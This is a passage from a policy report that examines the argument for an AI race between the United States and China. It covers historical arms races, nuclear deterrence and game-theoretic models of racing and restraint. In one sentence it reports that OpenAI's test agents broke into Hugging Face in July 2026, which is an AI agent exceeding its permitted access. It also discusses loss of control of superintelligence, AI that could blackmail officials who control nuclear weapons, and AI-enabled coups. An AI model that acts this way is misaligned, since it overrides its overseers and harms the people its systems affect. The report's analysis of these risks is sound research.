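A Transformer article on how technology companies profit from the race argument draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom also wrote the article. The article dates the American fear of losing to 2017, when China's government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. In the following years, the military contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited the Chinese threat while pressing for more Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

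Military buyers might have wanted these products anyway, so the contracts don't prove that the story worked. The range of policies the story has supported is more striking. The Biden administration used it to justify restricting exports, and the Trump administration used it to justify loosening regulation at home. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, a critique of the industry, describes the main benefit to American companies as patronage from their own government and perhaps from others. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

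Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. Such groups are hard to ignore because the people who know most about a technology are often the people who sell it. A government can still ask how likely a source would be to give the same warning if it were false. Suppose a contractor would warn of a Chinese race 95% of the time if there were one and 90% if there were not. A government that began with even odds should then be only 51% sure that there is a race after hearing the warning. If the warning came instead from an independent analyst who would give it 80% of the time when there was a race and 20% when there was not, the government should be 80% sure.

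The same test applies to people who deny the threat, including Chinese state media. Transformer's main funder is a foundation that also supported RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that Transformer describes as apparent influences on Biden's policy. Transformer's criticism therefore goes against its own interest, which makes the criticism a little more credible.

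In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sold AI services to the Pentagon. By November 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer, and he warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He wanted the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions". The later warning deserves more weight than the advertisement because it could lead to restrictions on his own company's work, although telling the public that superintelligence is arriving also helps a company that hopes to sell it.

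## Is a state defeated if it does not match a rival's technology?

Even a rival that is certain to build a technology threatens a group's survival only if the technology lets the rival win and the group has no other protection. These conditions are the second and third premises of the race argument. Both depend on the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first side to obtain a technology is than the second. This advantage threatens the second side's survival only if it is big enough to decide a war and lasts long enough for the winner to use it.

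### What being first was worth

The British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* joined the fleet in December 1906 with ten 12-inch guns, when most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster than them. It outclassed every other British battleship as well as every German one. Britain had spent decades building a much larger fleet than Germany's, and critics at home complained that the navy had made that fleet obsolete. If a country has 40 old battleships to its rival's 20 and then builds one ship that outclasses them all, its lead in the most advanced battleships falls from 20 to one.

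Britain had a reason to build HMS *Dreadnought* anyway, because American and Japanese designers were already planning similar ships. But Germany's first dreadnought, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, less than three years after Britain's. Britain stayed ahead by building more of the new ships, and in August 1914 it had roughly three dreadnought battleships for every two German ones. Its safety depended on its shipyards and its willingness to pay for ships, and it would have needed both even if another country had built the first dreadnought.

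The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with at a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and made few concessions. Over the next four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

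The monopoly brought so little leverage partly because the United States had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. Military planners doubted that so few could stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Soviet leaders also did not expect the Americans to destroy cities over the make-up of the Polish government. The monopoly may still have deterred something worse, such as an attack on the aircraft supplying Berlin. A more ruthless government might also have gained more from those four years, since American leaders rejected proposals to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The case therefore shows that a monopoly on a terrible weapon does not automatically bring domination, but not that such a monopoly is safe whoever holds it.

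### Why some rivals catch up quickly

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The historian David Holloway judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without such help by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than they did.

The Soviets also learned from Hiroshima, without needing spies, that a bomb would work. Suppose a programme costs 10 and is worth 30 if it succeeds. A government that sees a 25% chance of success expects a return of 7.5, less than the cost, and should not fund it. Once a rival has succeeded, the chance may be close to 100%, and the programme is clearly worth funding. The first state to use a new technology therefore reveals one of its most valuable secrets, which is that the technology works. The Soviets still lacked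 uranium, however, and the shortage held their programme back until new mines opened, many of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become too complicated for countries behind the leader to catch up by copying what others paid to invent. Scholars used to assume that these countries had such an "advantage of backwardness". Gilli and Gilli write that Imperial Germany could build a match for the *Dreadnought*, while China was struggling to upgrade its jet fighters to rival American ones.

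Part of the difficulty is making the pieces work together. A machine with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that could interfere with each other, and one with 1,000 parts has about 500,000. Much of the knowledge needed to prevent this interference is tacit, meaning engineers learn it on the job and can't fully write it down, so stealing the drawings doesn't provide it. Small errors also matter more than they once did. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis point out that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance on each flight, the engine would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 flights. China's J-15 naval fighter had trouble with both its engines and its software.

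Robert Farley, who studies military technology, objected in The Diplomat (2019) that export controls, patents and nonproliferation treaties also slow imitation. He noted that the treaties exist because technical barriers alone are not enough. If he is right, some of the delay that the Gillis attribute to complexity depends on governments continuing to enforce these rules. Their evidence is also several years old, and China has since built its J-20 stealth fighter in large numbers. The J-20 entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22. That is a much longer lead than the *Dreadnought* gave Britain, but China survived those years without a comparable aircraft.

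Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, questions whether being first is what matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power mainly by spreading through a whole economy, which takes decades. Before the First World War Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled further ahead economically because it was better at spreading machine tools and standardised production from one industry to the next. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because of its success in electronics. It did not, which Ding attributes to the wider use of computers in the United States. He credits the training of large numbers of ordinary engineers more than the genius of a few inventors.

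Ding's evidence comes from a handful of industrial revolutions, and his theory is about economic leadership, so it does not rule out a sudden military breakthrough. But if he is right about AI, a country loses little by letting a rival invent something first, provided that it adopts the invention later. If it refuses to use the technology, it loses a little more every year. His argument is therefore a reason against both racing to invent a technology first and abstaining from it for long.

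### Protection without copying

States can respond to a rival's weapon without copying it or surrendering. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains their choices by the money and organisational capacity that a new way of fighting demands. Organisational capacity is the ability of an army or navy to change how it recruits, trains and operates. A cheap innovation that fits existing habits spreads quickly, and the first state to have it gains little. An expensive one that also forces a navy to reorganise spreads slowly, so the few states that manage it can keep their advantage for a long time. States that can't or won't adopt an innovation can instead counter it, form alliances or move towards neutrality, according to Horowitz's dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*.

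Aircraft carriers are expensive and require extensive reorganisation. A navy needs the ship, the aircraft, the escorts and years of practice in landing on a moving deck. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War the Japanese and American navies used carriers better. For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union built submarines and long-range bombers with missiles to sink American carriers instead of trying to match them. China similarly relied on land-based missiles before it had any carriers, and James Fearon, whose model of arms races appears earlier in this report, considers the exposure of American forces in the western Pacific to Chinese missiles "already a big problem".

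No war has tested Soviet or Chinese missiles against an American carrier, so nobody knows exactly how well this protection works. Missiles can keep a hostile fleet away from the coast, but they can't replace a carrier in supporting an ally on the other side of the world. A state may therefore need carriers for global influence, but it may not need them to avoid conquest, and the race argument is about survival.

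The Soviet response to American missile defence followed the same logic. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles useless. The Soviet weapons industry began work on its own defences, but Soviet scientists advised their leaders that it would be cheaper to defeat the American system than to copy it. The Soviet Union could add warheads and decoys, or build missiles whose engines burned out before American weapons could aim at them. Mikhail Gorbachev called this an asymmetrical response. The American negotiator Paul Nitze had already accepted the point in 1985, when he said that a defence was worth building only if adding to it cost less than adding to the offence. If stopping a warhead costs three times as much as building one, the side with the defence will lose the competition even if its technology is better.

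Concern about American missile defence appears to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would avoid missile defences by carrying a nuclear weapon to an enemy coast underwater. Such a counter may be no more ethical than the technology it counters, so a state that rejects a technology on moral grounds has to examine its substitutes just as closely.

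Japan and Germany have no nuclear weapons of their own and rely on those of their ally, the United States, for protection. Their refusal to build nuclear weapons therefore works partly because the United States built them. They also have to trust that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend countering for advanced AI too. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare counters to a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than stake everything on winning. They are not recommending refusal, since their strategy puts no limit on the pace of American progress. But it assumes that a well-prepared country could survive coming second, which the race argument denies.

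### When refusing a gift makes sense

*Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which a country that is behind can do better by refusing a technology, even if it is free. Two countries, a leader and a laggard, each divide their resources between arms and consumer goods. Part of what they produce is safe, and the rest goes into a common pool that they divide in proportion to their arms. Before they arm, the leader can offer its technology and the laggard can accept or refuse it.

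The laggard always gains from a technology that improves the production of arms alone or of arms and consumer goods alike, but it can lose from one that improves only the production of consumer goods. The table uses the model's equations, assuming that 45% of output is safe and that the countries are equally good at making arms. A payoff of 1 for the laggard equals the amount the leader could produce if it spent nothing on arms.

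| Laggard's productivity in consumer goods, compared with the leader's | Laggard's spending on arms | Leader's spending on arms | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 85% of its resources | 8% of its resources | 0.47 |
| **20%** | 53% | 16% | 0.44 |
| **100%** | 28% | 28% | 0.73 |

When the laggard is 5% as productive as the leader, it gives up almost nothing by making arms, so it arms heavily and takes 91% of the pool the two states fight over. A technology that raises its productivity to 20% of the leader's gives it a reason to move people from arms factories into ordinary ones. The leader then has more to gain from fighting over the pool, so it arms more, and the laggard's share drops to 77%. This loss outweighs the value of the laggard's extra goods, so it should refuse the technology. It would break even if it could absorb the technology well enough to reach about a third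 of the leader's productivity, and it should accept if it could exceed that level.

The result holds only in a narrow range of cases. The laggard has to start far behind and be poor at absorbing new methods, and it never benefits from refusing if all output is open to seizure or if more than about 71% of it is safe. The countries also meet only once, and neither can conquer the other, so the model can't be used to judge whether refusing would put a state's survival at risk. AI improves both arms and consumer goods, and in the model the laggard always wants a technology of that kind. The leader may want to withhold it, which is roughly the American case for restricting chip sales to China. Camacho and colleagues have shown that rejecting a better technology can be rational for purely selfish reasons, but their result doesn't support refusing AI.

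### Would AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes a strong case for the second premise. He compares a future lead in superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed much of Iraq's army in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. He thinks that even nuclear weapons might not protect the side that is behind, because better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and better defences could stop any missiles that remained.

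Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea is poor and small, and the United States has thousands more warheads, but the United States still can't invade it safely. Before nuclear weapons, a country that weak would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon compares past wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the side with the better army.

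To escape this situation, a country with advanced AI would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores, and hit them all at almost the same moment. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% it has an 82% chance, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of losing a city. The attacker could not rehearse the strike, so it would not know whether its figure was 99.9% or 90%.

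This arithmetic assumes that each submarine's chance of being found is independent of the others', but one breakthrough in detection might expose them all at once. Fearon answers that a rival has several kinds of weapon and many time-tested tricks, such as decoys, random movements and control systems disconnected from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough to protect a state, because a desperate rival could smuggle bombs into its cities the way criminals smuggle drugs.

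He acknowledges exceptions. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. AI could also help a country seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, or defeat a country with no nuclear weapons. A side that could disable its enemy's military networks while protecting its own might gain a large temporary advantage. Even a failed attempt to escape retaliation is dangerous, because a government that fears losing its deterrent may put its weapons on hair-trigger alert or strike first.

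Fearon begins by calling the end of nuclear deterrence "not likely" and ends by saying that AI "will not" cause it. His arguments better support the first claim, because they depend on the threatened state noticing the danger and fixing its forces in time. Navies take more than a decade to design and build a new class of submarine, so a very fast improvement in AI could leave a deterrent weak for years. Still, supporters of the race argument now have to explain how AI would defeat every kind of nuclear delivery before the other side could respond, rather than only claim that AI will be very powerful.

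### How far ahead American AI is

The length of a lead in months matters because a lead has to last long enough to be useful. Estimates of the American lead differ, partly because they use different measures. The figures below come from The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

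| Test, and date of the figures in 2026 | Best American result | Chinese result |
|---|---|---|
| **LiveBench, general questions and tasks (October)** | 83.4 | 81.1 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| **Artificial Analysis index, many benchmarks combined (November)** | 65 | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| **ExploitBench, turning software flaws into attacks (July)** | 76.2% (average of the leading models) | 32.2% (Kimi K3) |

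Bloomberg Intelligence, an investment research group, used the LiveBench scores to put the American lead at a record low of 3%. But when both models get most questions right, a small difference in scores can mean a larger relative difference in mistakes. DeepSeek lost about 14% more points than the American model. The gap is wider on harder tasks. British and American government testers found that the leading American models could take full control of the target in 20 of 41 hacking tasks, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them.

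The lead is short when measured in time. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It says the gap could reach nine months, partly because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a rival's. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

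AI resembles both the atomic bomb and the jet fighter. The model is easier to copy than an engine, because anyone who steals the file has the whole model, and a rival can copy much of it from its answers alone. The chips used to train and run it are as hard to imitate as anything the Gillis describe.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so China's lag is closely related to the gap between open models and the closed ones that companies keep private. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the best open models matching closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The comparison covered hacking tasks and may not hold for other abilities. The gap matters to a country with no AI companies of its own because, as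 long as developers keep publishing their models, that country could refuse to build advanced AI and still use models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

A lead of four to nine months is much shorter than the three years Britain had with the *Dreadnought* or the four years the United States had with the bomb, neither of which led to the conquest of the main rival. But AI improves faster than battleships did, so the comparison could mislead. A state six months behind has about 70% of the leader's power if the technology doubles in power every year, but only a quarter if it doubles every three months. The lead could also grow if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, since whoever started first would then speed up first. But a military has to manufacture a new weapon, train people to use it and plan around it before it can help win a battle, and that usually takes years.

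The uncertainty affects policy because a country can always say that its lead is too small. In the essay that proposed an AI slowdown, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that the real obstacle to slowing down is anxiety, since China has stayed behind on the main measures of AI capability while Americans keep describing it as about to win. She is probably right that no lead can be large enough if nobody sets a target. But worrying about a gap of a few months isn't irrational if one believes that progress is about to accelerate.

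### When not matching is fatal

At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese fighters in a morning and lost about 50 men. The Sudanese government fell soon afterwards. In cases like this, the race argument's second and third premises were true. The invader wanted the country, its weapons decided the battle, and the defenders had no ally, no way to counter those weapons, and no time to find either.

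Ethiopia's history shows how much each of these conditions matters. Ethiopia did not have the industry to make modern weapons, but Emperor Menelik II bought rifles and cannon from European suppliers, and in 1896 his army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas. Ethiopia could not buy enough weapons to defend itself, the League of Nations imposed sanctions too weak to stop the war, and Italy conquered the country in seven months. Ethiopia had not refused any technology between the two wars, but Italy's advantage had grown and Ethiopia was less able to get protection from others.

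Failing to match a rival's technology is fatal when the rival is willing to use it for conquest and can win before the threatened state can copy it, counter it or find a protector. The United States and China each have nuclear weapons that the other can't reliably destroy, so falling behind in AI would be fatal to either only if the other could use AI to overcome those weapons before their owner could fix the weakness. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and no treaty that obliges anyone to defend it, so it has a much stronger case that its survival depends on matching a rival's technology than the United States or China do, though they make that argument most often.

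## What if the technology endangers those who build it?

The fourth premise of the race argument is that pursuing a technology is less dangerous than going without it. This is fairly safe to assume for a battleship or a jet fighter, because neither can ruin the country that builds it. The assumption is much less safe for a pathogen that could escape from a laboratory, or for an AI system that its developers could not control.

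The danger is a weaker reason not to race when a rival is racing, because a government that stays out will still face much of it. A government's decision depends on how much worse a disaster would be than defeat, and on whether one more builder makes a disaster more likely.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its skill minus its care, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's level of care is the probability that the AI is safe, so a winner with a care level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

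A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a team values a rival's safe win depends on what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

The table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster when every team makes its best choice in a race where skill varies between 0 and 2.

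| | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone's skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk because a team that hates the thought of a rival winning will accept more danger to prevent it. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, because a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning therefore loses less by being careless than a team with an even chance.

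When everyone's skill is public, the leader knows how close the runner-up is and can take only as much care as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's care is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At that level, the runner-up could overtake only by dropping all care, which would make disaster certain. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would have a reason to cut corners and pass it. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its care to 0.6 with the same lead.

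These results have exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, making everyone's skill public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, adding teams makes disaster less likely, because only unskilled teams take risks and an unskilled team seldom wins against many others.

Later work mostly supports the worry that having more developers increases the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Rendall and colleagues give a reason unrelated to speed. Even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The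 more developers there are, the more likely at least one of them is to mistake a dangerous system for a safe one.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the most careful team builds the AI if it can, so no team truly refuses to build it. The model also leaves out teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Teams that think a disaster is far worse than defeat have low enmity in this model, so they tend to take more care.

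### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that even the prospect of a terrible disaster may not lead to restraint. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal pace of development and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents the harm from lost control, misuse or war.

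Accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also brings a loss of c. If the gain is larger than the loss, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, they are in a stag hunt. Suppose AGI is worth 10 (A) to the country that builds it first and 2 (B) to the other, and a slower country has a 25% chance (x) of being first. The gain is then 0.25 × 8, or 2, so the countries are in a stag hunt if c is above 2.

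With a cost of 5, each country gets 6 if both keep to the normal pace, 3 if it accelerates alone, 1 if both accelerate and −1 if only its rival accelerates. A country that expects its rival to accelerate therefore does 2 better by accelerating too. The difference would still be 2 if the cost were 5,000, because the rival's acceleration brings on the whole cost either way.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to AGI, makes the same point about a wider class of races. It argues that when a disaster would harm every player, whoever caused it, the size of the harm deters nobody, because the harm cancels out when each player compares its options. The paper acknowledges that many people instead expect a big enough disaster to frighten everyone into restraint.

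This danger supports refusing a technology if the rival does too, but it gives a country no reason to refuse alone. In the RAND model, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least the gain from accelerating divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If the gain is 2 and the loss is 5, that threshold is 40%. If the loss is 50, the threshold falls to 4%, so a worse catastrophe makes mutual restraint easier to reach.

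Abraham and colleagues also studied a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn smaller returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose the cost is only 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, neither country gains by switching to acceleration as long as careful development earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. The condition is also hard to meet from the start, because faster development would normally bring products to market sooner, though an accident that angered the public could reverse that advantage.

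All of these results assume that one accelerating country does as much damage as two. Abraham and her co-authors mention the case where a second accelerating country adds to the risk, but only as a possible extension.

### How bad does the catastrophe have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which holding back alone can be rational. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. But the paper's formulas are simple enough for anyone to check.

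Two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes all, a safe defeat is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −C, so C is the harm of catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win. If C is 5, for example, a government would accept at most a one-in-six chance of catastrophe to turn a certain but safe defeat into victory.

If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing state that wins causes none. Racing also makes a state faster, which helps more when the technology is less uncertain, because small advantages then decide the race. With equal capabilities and an uncertainty of 0.1, a state that races alone wins about 82% of the time. The formulas give these payoffs when C is 5.

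| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state pauses** | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| **This state races** | 0.08 | −0.33 |

A state that races alone gets a payoff of only 0.08 because even a winner has a 15% chance of losing 5. The game is a stag hunt, and a state does better by pausing if it thinks its rival is at least 20% likely to pause.

The game depends on C. The last column of the table below expresses C as the highest risk of catastrophe that a government would accept to win rather than lose safely.

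| C | Game | Highest risk the government would accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Below about 1.6** | Prisoner's dilemma, so each side races | More than 39% |
| **About 1.6 to 8.9** | Stag hunt, so trust decides | 10% to 39% |
| **Above about 8.9** | Pausing is the dominant strategy | Less than 10% |

On these figures, only a government willing to run a risk of almost 40% is in a prisoner's dilemma. Few governments would admit to that, so anyone who accepts the 15% figure and still calls the race a prisoner's dilemma needs to explain why.

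The boundaries move a lot when the other numbers change. If the uncertainty is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the prisoner's dilemma ends at a C of about 0.8, and pausing becomes dominant at about 2.2. Roussel and his co-authors based the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Typical forecasts of human extinction are closer to 5%. With a 5% risk, the prisoner's dilemma extends to a C of about 2.9, though pausing is already dominant above 5.2, because in this model a state that cuts fewer corners also gains less speed. The surveys also covered the danger of AI in general, whereas the risk in the model is the extra danger from racing.

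A gap in capability can leave the two sides with opposite best choices. Suppose C is 2.5 and one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader's best choice is to pause even if the other state races, because it still has a 62% chance of winning and a win without racing is safe. The other state's best choice is to race even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". In such a case, American restraint would not lead China to hold back, however well each side could observe the other.

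They argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite public letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that more people worry about AI, but not that estimates of C are rising, because C compares catastrophe with victory and a government can become more afraid of AI and more eager to win at the same time.

### Does a second racer add danger?

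"Pausing" in this model is closer to building with every possible precaution than to refusing the technology. A state that pauses still wins 18% of the time against a racing rival, and if both sides pause, one of them builds superintelligence safely. A state that refuses to build can't win, so the model makes restraint look better than it would be for that state.

Suppose instead that a refuser never wins and its rival is certain to race. The table compares refusing with racing under two assumptions about where the danger comes from, using the same 15% risk and equal capabilities.

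| | Catastrophe | Safe victory | Safe defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuse, and the rival builds alone** | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| **Race, when only the winner's system is dangerous** | 15% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| **Race, when each racer adds a separate 15% risk** | 28% | 36% | 36% |

If only the winner's system is dangerous, a state whose rival races should race too, however terrible a catastrophe would be, because racing gives it a 42.5% chance of victory without making catastrophe more likely. If each racer adds its own risk, racing gives the state a 36% chance of victory but raises the chance of catastrophe by almost 13 percentage points. Refusing is then better if C is above about 2.8, as it is for any government that would not accept a 26% risk of catastrophe to avoid a defeat without catastrophe.

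A second racer can also increase the danger by making the first one hurry. Suppose only the winner's system is dangerous, and a rival with no competitor would take its time and run a 5% risk, while a contest would raise the risk to 15% for both sides. Refusing is then better if C is above 4.25. So a government needs to know how its own entry would change the total risk, which it can't learn from a forecast of how dangerous AI is overall.

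With a dangerous pathogen, each additional laboratory fairly clearly adds risk, because the pathogen could escape from it. With AI, there are arguments both ways. Nobody had won any race when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which suggests that every developer of powerful systems adds some risk. The losing side might also finish its own system after the winner does. But if two countries train their systems in the same way, the systems may share the same flaws. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so the second adds less risk than a separate 15%.

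In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a danger that depends on the most advanced system. Two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm that is behind adds no danger of its own by catching up.

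They find that both firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either outcome is possible. Suppose racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, and profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race but by 4% when both keep pace with safety research. Two equally advanced firms are then better off with mutual restraint if the yearly risk is above 6%, the difference between the two growth rates. They still might not hold back, because each may be tempted to get ahead. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but a race always remains possible, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

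Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms that care only about profit, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that cared about the lives lost in a disaster would find restraint easier than these firms do.

If the firms can hide new capabilities for a time, restraint becomes harder, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but their teams choose only once, so a leader can use that knowledge only to decide how much care to give up to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, and the threat of a response keeps each of them from racing. A contest that lasts for years is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, so openness about capabilities probably reduces the danger as long as a country that sees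 its rival speed up still has time to react.

### Dangers that come with a decisive lead

The second premise of the race argument, that whoever has the technology can dominate whoever lacks it, makes the fourth harder to defend. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They reason that such an advantage requires extremely fast progress, since rivals could copy or interfere with anything that developed gradually. But developers are also most likely to lose control when progress is fast, because methods that restrain one generation of AI may fail on the next, and developers would have little time to find new ones. If they lost control of a system that could defeat any army, it could defeat their own country's army too.

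Some powerful technologies can be controlled, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. But if supporters of the race argument describe superintelligence as all-powerful to show that the race is worth winning, they can't then treat its risk as an ordinary engineering problem.

The few officials or executives who controlled such a system would also have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A country that races to build the system to protect its democracy from a foreign dictatorship could lose that democracy to the people running the project.

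Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They say that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both countries prefer mutual restraint. This claim is too strong, because a small risk is enough only for a government that fears catastrophe far more than it wants to win. Suppose restraint leaves a country halfway between victory and defeat, while racing alone ends in either victory or catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the country prefers restraint only when the gap between defeat and catastrophe is more than 4 times the gap between victory and defeat. If the risk is 1%, the first gap must be more than 49 times the second.

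A government that fears losing control of superintelligence might still decide to build it. In one of the paper's examples, a government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government doesn't, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. If the government considers domination as bad as extinction, it will build. If all of the 20% were domination, it would hold back only if it considered extinction more than twice as bad as domination.

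### Would a rival attack the leader?

If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think China could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited.

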